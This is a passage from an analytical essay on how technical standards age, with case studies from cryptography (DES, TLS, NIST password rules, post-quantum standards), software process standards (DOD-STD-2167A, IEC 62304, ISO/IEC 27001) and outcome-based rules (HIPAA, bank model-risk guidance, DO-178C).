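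The 2017 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised against composition rules and scheduled password changes, using the words "should not". The 2025 edition changed this to "shall not", which made the advice a requirement. A system that relies on a password alone must now require at least 15 characters and reject any password on a list of common or stolen ones. It must force a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The 2025 edition took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025).

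NIST advised against composition rules five years after the 2012 study and forbade them eight years after that. A security manager who followed the 2004 advice in the meantime put effort into rules that did little good and may have made passwords easier to guess, whereas complying with the DES standard did not make DES weaker.

### How long each change took

| Old method | Weakness or better method shown | Text changed | Old method no longer accepted | Years to new text | Years to the end |
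|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1997, first public break | 1999 | 2007 | 2 | 10 |
| SHA-1 for signatures | 2005, attack published | 2006 | 2013, with exceptions | 1 | 8 |
| SSL and TLS 1.0 in PCI DSS | 2014, NIST's judgement | 2015 | 2018, some terminals exempt | 1 | 4 |
| Password composition rules | 2012, comparison of policies | 2017 | 2025 | 5 | 13 |

In all four cases, phasing out the old method after the text changed took longer than changing the text. For the three cryptographic methods, a usable instruction appeared within two years, which is faster than most ISO projects. But the count starts late, which makes the response look faster. Counting from Diffie and Hellman's warning, the new DES text took 22 years, and TLS 1.2 had been available for seven years when PCI DSS dropped SSL. These are also famous cases that a well-funded agency was watching, so less prominent standards have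 probably done worse.

### Post-quantum cryptography

NIST published replacements for RSA and similar public-key methods before any quantum computer was large enough to break the keys in real use. Computers use these methods to agree on secret keys and to check each other's identity over the internet. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large quantum computer break them. NIST opened a competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

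Starting early made sense because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a quantum computer exists, and because replacing the cryptography in millions of products takes years. Critics of DES made similar points in 1977. Measured from Shor's paper, the work was slow, with 22 years before NIST opened the competition and eight more before it published. But those eight years gave researchers time to find flaws in the candidates. In 2022 they broke SIKE, which had survived several rounds, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had rushed to choose SIKE, it would have replaced a method that a quantum computer might one day break with one that an ordinary computer could already break.

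The new standards then turned out to be useful against a threat they weren't designed for. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had told the US government, which was already calling for a faster move to those standards, and are not publishing their methods.

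Partly by luck, standards designed to resist quantum computers also avoid these weaknesses. But because NIST had already named the replacements, the government could tell people what to switch to as soon as they needed to know. If NIST had instead started a competition in December 2026 and taken as long as last time, it would have published the standards in 2034 or 2035.

However, a published standard protects only those who adopt it. More than two years after August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were still several years from finishing the change. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Also, not every method designed to resist quantum computers is safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that is not among the three standards.

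### The case for naming a technique, and the case against

The main advantage of naming a technique is that anyone can test compliance. An auditor can connect to a payment server and see which versions of TLS it accepts, without having to judge the company's reasoning. Withdrawing a technique is equally definite, as NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) shows. NIST had already stopped certifying new DES products in February 2005. It marked each certified product that used DES as valid only until 19 May 2007, after which agencies could no longer use products that had no other approved cipher. Such an order is possible only if records show which algorithms each product uses and there is a named replacement to buy.

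Naming one algorithm also concentrates research on it. A generation of academic cryptographers learned cryptography by attacking DES, and after a quarter of a century they had found it remarkably resistant to everything except trying all the keys. Over the same period, according to NIST's history, experts broke many home-made ciphers in commercial software after a few days of study. A standard that let each company choose its own cipher would have left far more people relying on ciphers like those.

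The objection to naming a technique in a standard is that the text keeps requiring or permitting it after it has failed, so organisations can satisfy an auditor without being safe. When the IETF banned TLS 1.0, that standard still required every conforming product to support a Triple DES option. A fixed number can also go out of date. DES set its key length at 56 bits while computers kept getting faster, and AI laws set fixed compute thresholds while hardware and methods keep improving.

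Naming a technique in a standard also gives people a reason to keep using it. In his foreword to EFF's book on the DES-cracking machine (1998), Diffie wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives". He expected the world's investment in DES equipment to outweigh any proof that DES was insecure, and DES to go on "pretending to protect information for decades". He was too pessimistic about the US government, which stopped accepting DES nine years later. But he was right that investment in a technique can delay its replacement, and the postponed TLS deadline is another example.

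The drafting style is not to blame for all of this. Merchants would have had customers with old browsers whatever PCI DSS required, and a vaguer standard would have given the council no deadline to postpone. The password rules are stronger evidence against naming techniques. When someone found a DES key in 56 hours, the failure was public and NIST had to respond. A password rule that merely works badly causes no such public failure, so it can stay in force until researchers measure its effects and a committee reads their findings.

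### Keeping the algorithms in a separate list

Drafters can reduce the problem by moving the names of techniques out of the main text. FIPS 140-2, the US standard for encryption products, requires products to use approved algorithms and lists those algorithms in an annex. When DES reached its final date in 2007, NIST's plan was to delete it from the annex without revising the rest of the standard. The 2025 password guideline likewise requires "approved cryptography", so it doesn't need a new edition each time NIST retires a cipher.

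Retiring a technique is harder when many internet standards name it. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) had to amend 84 other documents, on subjects from email to internet telephony, to ban the old versions of TLS. The amendments also removed statements that TLS 1.0 was the most widely deployed version and would work with the most systems, which had long been untrue. Issuing all the changes in one document was efficient, but someone first had to find every mention of the old versions.

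A list of approved algorithms helps only if products can follow it. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 have SHA-1 built into the opening exchange between two computers, and neither version lets them agree on a stronger hash for the signatures in that exchange. The only way to remove SHA-1 was to replace the whole protocol. TLS 1.2 lets the two sides choose a newer hash, which cryptographers call algorithm agility. But a product that supports many options is easier to configure badly, and an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weakest option they share. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones.

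Separate lists also need an owner with the authority to change them quickly. NIST can do this for federal agencies. An ISO committee would normally have to follow the full amendment procedure, unless it had set up a maintenance agency for the list. Updating a list faster also doesn't help a shop with old card terminals, because it shortens only the wait for new text, which was already the shorter part of the delay in all four cases.

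PCI DSS has since stopped listing required versions of TLS, and the definition of strong cryptography is in a glossary. PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS define which versions of TLS must be used?* explains that "early TLS" now means any version vulnerable to a known exploit, including at least 1.0 and 1.1. A new attack can therefore make a version unacceptable on the day it becomes public, before the council has met. But a shop has to follow the research or pay someone who does, and an auditor can no longer settle every case by comparing a version number with a list. To make sure that companies check, the standard also requires them to keep an inventory of the cryptography they use and review it at least every 12 months, according to slides on version 4.0 by Vui Huang Tea of the bank Swedbank, and this requirement doesn't name any algorithm.

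## Standards that prescribe a process: defence software, agile development and cloud security

Process-based standards for software and information security have fallen years behind common practice, and Tamura found that Japan withdrew management-system standards at about twice the rate of civil engineering standards. This happened even though process requirements ought to age slowly. The yearly review of cryptography in PCI DSS, for example, specifies no cipher that someone might break, and each new risk assessment lets the company respond to whatever has changed.

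### When regulators ask for a plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can intervene when a firm plans its work, when it does the work or when the results appear. Requiring a specific technology suits an industry where firms are similar and the regulator knows what works, while a performance target suits one where results can be measured cheaply. If firms differ too much for a single rule and the results are hard to measure, the regulator can still require each firm to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records.

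Meat plants and juice makers have different hazards, and inspectors can't test every package for bacteria. US regulators therefore require both to work out where contamination could enter and to monitor those points. Information security poses the same two problems, since companies run very different systems and a year without a breach may just be luck. The AI management standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are based on similar reasoning.

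The weakness is that the firm knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm from a failure. It may write an inadequate plan to save money, or write a good one and ignore it. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the plan is adequate and whether staff follow it, which takes more expertise than checking that the firm has installed a specified device. If they check only that a plan exists, the firm has little reason to write a good one.

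### DOD-STD-2167A and the waterfall

In February 1988 the US Department of Defense issued a new standard, *DOD-STD-2167A*, for contractors who wrote its software. The standard states that it does not favour any development method, and it gives rapid prototyping as an example of one that contractors might choose. It lists eight activities, from analysing the requirements of the whole system to testing it, and allows them to overlap and repeat.

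Many contractors and officials nevertheless read the standard as requiring the waterfall model, in which a team finishes the requirements, design, code and testing in that order, going through each stage once. They had good reason to read it that way because of the paperwork it required. The contractor had to write a complete set of software requirements and present it at a formal review. Once the Department approved the document, it became the baseline for the project. The standard then set out a document and review for the preliminary design, and another of each for the detailed design, before its section on coding. It came with 17 types of document and referred to six kinds of formal review and two kinds of audit. If users tried an early version and disliked it, the contractor had to reopen documents that the Department had already approved.

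The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD Defense System Software Development* (1985), already allowed developers to work in stages, describing an "incremental build" approach with overlapping phases.

The alternative, building software in repeated rounds, was already well known. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) traces it back to the 1950s. In 1972 an IBM team began building the command system for the first Trident submarine. The system had more than a million lines of code, and late delivery carried a penalty of $100,000 a day. The team built it in four rounds of about six months each. IBM later wrote the space shuttle's main flight software in 17 rounds over 31 months, because NASA's requirements kept changing. Even Winston Royce, whose 1970 paper many people cite as the origin of the waterfall method, advised building a new kind of system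 twice and delivering the second version.

The principal creator of the 1985 standard later told an interviewer that he regretted it. He had consulted colleagues and the literature, which recommended the waterfall model, and he had never heard of iterative development. Defence contractors had been using iterative development successfully for over a decade, so the standard lagged behind practice because its creator did not know about the method, not because drafting was slow.

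The Department heard about this before it issued the 1988 edition. A task force chaired by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks had studied the draft, and the Defense Science Board (1987) forwarded its report in October, almost five months before publication. According to the task force, the 1985 standard codified "the best 1975 thinking". Since then, software engineers had learned that setting the requirements is the hardest part, and that users need to try a prototype before they know what they want. The task force recommended leaving requirements open until perhaps a third of the way through procurement. It called the draft of 2167A a step in the right direction that did not go "nearly far enough", and asked the Department to remove whatever still depended on the waterfall model.

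Of the three ways a standard can go out of date, 2167A is an example of relying on a false assumption, not of requiring a superseded method. Its documents and reviews made sense only if people could state the requirements correctly before anyone had built anything.

In December 1994 the Department of Defense replaced DOD-STD-2167A with *MIL-STD-498* (1994), which repeats the disclaimer about methods almost word for word. But developers no longer had to carry out the activities in the order listed. They could deliver the software in several "builds" and leave some requirements undefined until the last one. A user briefing, *Changes from DOD-STD-2167A to MIL-STD-498* (1995), describes the old formal reviews as often unproductive "dog and pony shows" that took contractors thousands of staff-hours to prepare. The new standard replaced them with frequent, informal reviews of the actual work. It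 also required developers to record information, in a design tool if they liked, rather than write documents. It had 22 document types, up from 17, but buyers were to order only the ones they needed.

An appendix to MIL-STD-498 warns that a buyer could cancel the standard's flexibility by ordering documents on a rigid schedule. Higher-level oversight rules had a similar effect. The National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) found that these rules still required a preliminary and a critical design review for every programme, and at least four formal decisions from senior officials in each development cycle. The rules allowed iterative work, but succeeding with it took "heroics" from programme managers. The Department had already cancelled MIL-STD-498 in May 1998 in favour of an industry standard, according to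 EverySpec's *MIL-STD-498 (Notice 1)* (1998).

There is no good survey of how many defence contractors worked iteratively, so the length of the lag depends on the starting point. Usable text appeared seven years after the task force's report, which treated iteration as the best modern practice but not yet the usual one, and 22 years after the Trident project. Practice lagged further, as shown by the programmes the National Research Council described 16 years after the text changed.

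### Agile development and medical devices

In February 2001, seventeen advocates of iterative methods met in Utah and agreed on the name "agile". In their manifesto, they valued working software over comprehensive documentation, and responding to change over following a plan. Agile teams typically work in cycles of a few weeks and revise the requirements as they go. A company that has to convince a regulator that its infusion pump is safe could easily conclude that agile methods are unsuitable for its work.

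The main international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, appeared five years later. Its introduction, quoted in Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, says the standard "does not prescribe a specific life cycle model". But according to RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, the order in which the standard lists the activities appears to suggest a waterfall. IEC's contents list also includes a figure of software as part of the V-model, a version of the waterfall that pairs each design stage with a testing stage.

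McHugh, McCaffery and Casey (2014), in *Adopting Agile Practices When Developing Software for Use in the Medical Domain*, asked people at 20 medical device companies in Ireland what was stopping them from using agile methods. Half the respondents followed a plan-driven life cycle. They believed that agile work contradicted the regulations, neglected risk management and involved too little upfront planning. After comparing these beliefs with the regulations, the researchers concluded that the only barriers were internal, such as the need to win over managers. The survey was so small that, even if the companies had been a random sample of Ireland's 160 or so manufacturers, a finding of one half would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

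The claim that there are "no external barriers" also seems too strong. The same paper notes that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to document requirements before implementing them, and that the FDA expects them to trace each requirement through every stage of development. An agile team can do this, but has to update the trace whenever a requirement changes. The team also can't put unfinished software into a hospital to get patients' feedback. A manager whose product needed approval could reasonably wait to see how inspectors reacted to another company's use of agile development.

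The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body for medical technology, addressed this uncertainty in a guidance document called TIR45. According to AAMI (2012), manufacturers and regulators had been asking which agile practices were appropriate, and enough companies had tried them to provide answers. A committee that included FDA staff matched suitable practices to the stages of IEC 62304. The document's main conclusion, according to the Johner Institute's *TIR 45 agile software development*, was that agile teams can comply with the regulations.

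TIR45 mostly settled how people should read the existing text of IEC 62304. It didn't change that text, and it couldn't bind an inspector. McHugh and his colleagues describe three companies, Abbott, Medtronic and Cochlear, that used agile practices successfully. Each fitted the practices that suited it into its existing planned process rather than adopting a complete agile method.

TIR45 counts as coverage because, unlike an ISO Technical Report, it contains recommendations. It is less clear when the lag should start. The National Research Council cites a survey, published in 2007, in which about a third of responding Microsoft engineers used agile methods, mostly for less than two years. The lag is about five years from that survey, or 11 from the Agile Manifesto. AAMI (2023) has since published a revised edition of TIR45. The main standard, IEC 62304, has been harder to replace. The entry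 for CENELEC's *Health software* (2021), a draft successor, records a decision to drop the project.

### Cloud services and ISO/IEC 27001

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. A company that moved its records to Amazon's service no longer controlled the building, the machines or the staff who looked after them.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its information security risks and choose safeguards, called controls. The company then compares its choices with a reference list in Annex A and justifies anything it has left out. This process doesn't depend on where the computers are, so a competent company could deal with cloud risks under the 2005 edition. The 2013 edition listed 114 controls, several of them about suppliers but none specifically about cloud services.

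ISO and IEC published a separate cloud code, ISO/IEC 27017, in December 2015. It adds seven controls, including one on agreeing which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. A company could be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 without using it. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 gained a cloud control only in October 2022, which calls for a process for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services. Companies certified to the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to switch to the new one.

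Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 19% of EU businesses with at least ten employees were using cloud services in 2014. The separate code came one year later, in 2015, and the control in the main standard came eight years later, in 2022. The old edition remained acceptable until 2025, 11 years after the Eurostat figure.

| Technique and text | Start of the count | Specific text published | Lag in years | Years from an early milestone |
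|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative development, MIL-STD-498 | 1987, task force report | 1994 | 7 | 22, from the Trident project |
| Agile development, TIR45 | About 2007, Microsoft survey | 2012 | About 5 | 11, from the manifesto |
| Cloud, ISO/IEC 27017 | 2014, Eurostat survey | 2015 | 1 | 9, from Amazon's launch |
| Cloud, ISO/IEC 27001 | 2014, Eurostat survey | 2022 | 8 | 16, from Amazon's launch |

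Most of these lags are longer than those for the three cryptographic methods, where new text appeared within two years. But a lag in a process standard may do less harm, because the general duty to assess risks applies in the meantime.

A bank case shows how far that duty can reach. In 2019 an intruder stole Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. The following year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to set up an effective risk assessment process before it moved to the cloud. The regulator didn't need a rule about cloud computing to do this, but it acted only after the theft, and it found that the bank's internal auditors had missed many of the weaknesses.

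### Does following the process make anyone safer?

The usual objection to process standards is that a firm can carry out every step and still be unsafe. Stevens and colleagues found 148 such problems in the three American standards they audited. Those standards also contain many technical rules, so the problem isn't limited to process requirements.

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones may not show whether certification works. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look effective even if it did nothing. Less careful firms can also be the ones more likely to seek it. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), checked websites that carried privacy seals against independent ratings of their safety. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy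 as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and badly run sites had the most to gain from its seal.

There is little evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 itself, partly because companies don't have to disclose every breach. The closest good evidence comes from American hospitals. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst and colleagues, followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. A statistical model separated hospitals that seemed to have built security into their work from those that seemed to have adopted it for show. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and it was less effective in the hospitals that seemed to have adopted it for show. The grouping is rough because it was inferred from features such as size, age and ownership, without observing what staff did. Still, the result is what Coglianese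 and Lazer's theory would predict if inspectors can't tell a working plan from one written for show.

The evidence on software defects is more favourable. Donald Harter, Chris Kemerer and Sandra Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a large software firm. Projects with more mature development processes were less likely to have severe defects, and the benefit was greater for large or complex systems. It was smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete, as Brooks's task force had said was normal for new military software. All the projects came from one firm, so the size of the effect may differ at others.

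Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, with similar uncertified ones and compared them before and after certification. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, a real benefit from a standard that mostly prescribes planning and review. But injuries are frequent and easy to count, so managers can see whether their plan is working. Serious data breaches are less frequent, so a company may go years without one and learn little about whether its security plan works.

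The auditor's incentives also matter. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification normally choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did for pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year randomised experiment there. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Every factory in the experiment had the same emission limits, but these auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

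## Standards that state an outcome: health data, bank models and aircraft software

The factories in Gujarat had to keep their emissions below a limit, and they could use any equipment that achieved this. Such a limit is an outcome-based rule in the strict sense. It fixes what to measure, how to measure it, under what conditions, and what result is acceptable. If M(T) is the measurement under test conditions T, and L is the limit, a factory complies when

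M(T) ≤ L

and nothing else about the factory matters.

American rules on medicine bottles work the same way, so a new kind of cap doesn't need a new rule. A manufacturer can design any cap it likes, but it has to test the bottle on children aged 42 to 51 months. At least 85% of them must fail to open it within five minutes. An adult then shows them how, and after five more minutes at least 80% must still have failed. Adults take a test too, and at least 90% of them have to pass.

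Many rules called outcome-based only state an aim, such as "reasonable security". They set no test or limit, so two competent inspectors can disagree about whether the same hospital complies. These rules, like a clause requiring "state-of-the-art encryption", rarely look out of date because regulators, courts and the regulated organisations decide later what they mean.

### The HIPAA Security Rule

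The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 required the US Department of Health and Human Services to set security standards for electronic patient records. The department published its Security Rule in February 2003. People commenting on the draft had warned that specific requirements would soon be obsolete and might hold back better technology. The department therefore wrote standards that were "as generic as possible", according to its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Hospitals, clinics and insurers had to protect records against reasonably anticipated threats, but they could choose which technology to use.

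Thirteen of the rule's more detailed instructions were compulsory. Others, including encryption, were "addressable", which meant that an organisation had to encrypt its records if that was reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If not, it had to write down why and adopt an equivalent safeguard where that was reasonable.

The wording of the HIPAA Security Rule has lasted very well. HHS made only minor changes in 2013, and the rule's main elements, such as risk analysis, access control and staff training, still appear in current cybersecurity guidance. Meanwhile, the share of American acute-care hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from under 10% in 2008 to almost 84% in 2015. But in January 2025 HHS proposed to replace much of the rule's flexibility with named measures. According to Higgins and Hafkey (2026), *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications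 now projected for July 2027*, organisations would have to use encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), keep an inventory of their equipment, scan for weaknesses every six months and have someone try to break into their systems every year. The proposal would also remove the "addressable" category.

HHS gives several reasons. Some organisations were treating "addressable" as "optional", and many seemed to weigh the cost of a safeguard more heavily than the risk. In 2016 and 2017 the department audited 166 healthcare organisations and insurers and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the healthcare organisations and insurers were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks, and 94% had failed to manage those risks adequately. In a 2021 survey of healthcare security staff, only half said their organisation encrypted data in transit throughout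 its systems.

In 2021, a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty that HHS had imposed on the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. A thief had stolen an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home, and staff had lost two unencrypted USB drives. The rule called for "a mechanism" to encrypt data but didn't specify how well the mechanism had to work. The court read the rule to mean that a hospital could create one by having employees sign an agreement to encrypt their devices. HHS disagrees, but it lost the argument over whether the rule required working encryption, after leaving the wording generic for 18 years.

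HHS also points out that the number of reported breaches doubled between 2018 and 2023, while the number of people affected rose more than tenfold, to over 160 million. This is weak evidence against the rule's wording, since hospitals were also connecting more of their systems and ransomware gangs were becoming more active. HHS believes that full compliance with the existing rule would have prevented or limited many of the breaches it investigated, and says that most existing duties would not change substantially. So the rule's main fault was that organisations could easily misread or ignore it and HHS had trouble proving them wrong, not that it left out new technology.

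During the 2013 revision, someone suggested that HHS remove the "addressable" label because it was ambiguous, but HHS kept it to preserve flexibility. HIPAA lets the department modify a standard once every 12 months, so the law didn't require the long gaps between revisions.

The proposal is not yet law. It had reached the "final rule stage", with publication expected in May 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the government has moved it to "long term actions" and now projects publication in July 2027. Healthcare providers object that the rule could cost billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026). If HHS meets the new date and keeps its proposed timetable, most duties will apply 240 days later, in February or March 2028, and the generic wording will have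 lasted 25 years.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Most people in banking call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data "into quantitative estimates".

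The guidance is only partly outcome-based. It lets the bank choose the model, but it sets no maximum error rate and describes activities such as testing, documentation and "effective challenge", which means criticism by informed people with enough independence and authority to get a model changed.

The definition covered machine learning without amendment. A neural network that turns a loan application into a probability of default produces a quantitative estimate, so it is a model. Advice to try extreme inputs and look for situations where a model becomes unreliable suits a neural network at least as well as an older statistical formula. Other passages fit less well, such as those saying that banks were supposed to explain a model's method in detail and compare it with alternative theories. A bank can write down every equation in a neural network and still be unable to say why it turned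 down a particular customer.

In 2021 five US agencies asked for information about how financial institutions used AI and what made it hard to manage, as Finextra's *Federal agencies seeks views on financial institutions use of artificial intelligence* reports. Some people read the flexible wording as stricter than it was, the opposite of the problem in healthcare. The OCC eventually had to confirm that small community banks did not need to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

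The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, after 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that measuring interpretability, or comparing a model with others, may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. It explicitly covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

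A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason is awkward because general principles are attractive mainly for their ability to cope with techniques the drafters haven't seen. The exclusion may also have narrowed the guidance, since a bank that asks a language model to rate a borrower's risk from one to ten gets a quantitative estimate, which arguably fell under the 2011 definition. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion on the grounds that no fixed framework could keep up.

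A better defence is that the usual tests for bank models don't make sense for generative AI, although the principles still do. Bank model guidance assumes that a model has a defined purpose and that someone can later compare its output with what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. A letter drafted by a chatbot has no later result to check it against, and the supplier may change the underlying model without the bank doing anything.

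Less than seven months later, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners, mostly about generative and agentic systems, which it calls "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may need tighter control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The OCC describes the framework as a "living document" and expects to update it regularly. However, it is not binding, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no new expectations for banks, although it shows them what examiners may look at.

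### Aircraft software

The standard for software on commercial aircraft is DO-178, from the American aviation body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, lasted until DO-178C replaced it in December 2011. Both editions consist largely of objectives, and more of them apply when a failure could do more harm. Under DO-178C, software whose failure could destroy the aircraft (Level A) must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure could have only minor effects (Level D) must meet 26.

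These objectives are measurable, but many of them measure the engineers' work and not the safety of the aircraft. Test coverage is the best example. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low *and* either its wheels are up *or* its flaps are in. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and one test that sets off the alarm might be enough here. Level B also requires tests in which the whole condition comes out both true and false. Level A requires engineers to show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself:

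| Test | Aircraft low | Wheels up | Flaps in | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the height, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. In each pair, the alarm is on in one test and off in the other. A condition with n independent parts needs at least n + 1 such tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 20 parts, that is at least 21 tests instead of about a million.

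The coverage objectives don't name a programming language, but they assume that engineers write requirements in words, turn them into code and then run the code. Three newer techniques departed from parts of that process. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains that developers wanted object-oriented code and modelling because large programs had become hard to manage line by line.

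In object-oriented code, a single line can call different procedures depending on the type of object it receives. Testing the line with one type counts towards coverage, even if nobody has tested the other types. In model-based development, engineers draw the design as a diagram that a computer can simulate, and a tool often generates the code from it. This made it unclear whether the diagram was a requirement or a design, and whether simulating it counted as testing the software. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every possible input. An engineer who proves code correct might not run any tests on it, and would then have no test coverage to report.

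DO-178B let a company propose an alternative method, but the company had to persuade the certification authority each time. Lionne's slides, *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* (2011), show that the committee behind DO-178C gave each of the three techniques its own subgroup. Each subgroup produced a supplement that overrides the main text where the two differ. The main text needed only "relatively modest changes", according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*. Some of these changes were unrelated to new techniques. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) has a section on "hidden objectives", duties that appeared in the 1992 text but not in its tables of objectives, so a company working from the tables could miss them.

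There is no good survey of how many avionics companies used each technique, so the dates below mark early evidence of use or serious interest in aviation.

| Technique | Start of the count | Years to the 2011 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based development | 1993, Airbus engineers describe generating flight-control code from diagrams | 18 |
| Object-oriented code | 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a handbook on its use in aircraft | 7 |
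| Formal methods | 2006, regulators certify the Airbus A380, for which engineers replaced some tests with proofs | 5 |

These lags would be shorter if counted from when each technique came into wide use. Formal methods may still not have been widely used in 2011, in which case their supplement came before wide use. But object-oriented languages were common in ordinary commercial software by the late 1990s, at least 12 years before their supplement. The FAA's handbook contained useful advice, but the agency said it wasn't official policy.

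With 19 years between editions, the content's average age was at least 9.5 years by the D + R/2 formula, even if the 1992 text was fully up to date when it was published. The supplements should make future updates easier, because a committee can add one without reopening the main text, but they didn't save any time in 2011, when everything came out together. Neural networks fit the standard even less well, since engineers can't trace their behaviour line by line to a requirement.

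DO-178 nevertheless has a strong safety record. In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby noted that no fatal airliner accident had been attributed to software, though nobody could say which parts of the standard were responsible. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings, killing 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, and DO-178C mostly deals with whether code meets its requirements, not whether the aircraft's designers chose the right ones.

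### The case for outcomes and its limits

In theory, outcome-based rules should age better than any other kind. Companies can adopt a better technique without waiting for a committee, and they have a reason to look for the cheapest way to reach the target. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese found that support for these rules was nearly universal but rested mostly on theory, with little research on how well they had worked.

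How well an outcome standard works depends largely on whether an inspector can check the outcome in time. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that required walls to keep out water for years but let builders choose the method. Many builders combined new kinds of cladding with untreated timber, and councils approved designs that nobody had tested for long periods. The timber rotted, and a 2009 estimate for the government put the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11 billion.

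A precise test creates a different problem, because companies can design products just to pass it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Even without cheating, a test can be wrong from the start or become less useful. The test for medicine bottles originally used adults aged 18 to 45. Older people struggled with caps that had passed, and some left the bottles open, which gave children no protection. In 1995 US regulators changed the test to use adults aged 50 to 70. A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between products, as happens to AI capability tests once every new model gets nearly full marks. Someone therefore has to maintain the test, just as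 NIST does its list of ciphers.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to make that chance 0.05 or less:

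T ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

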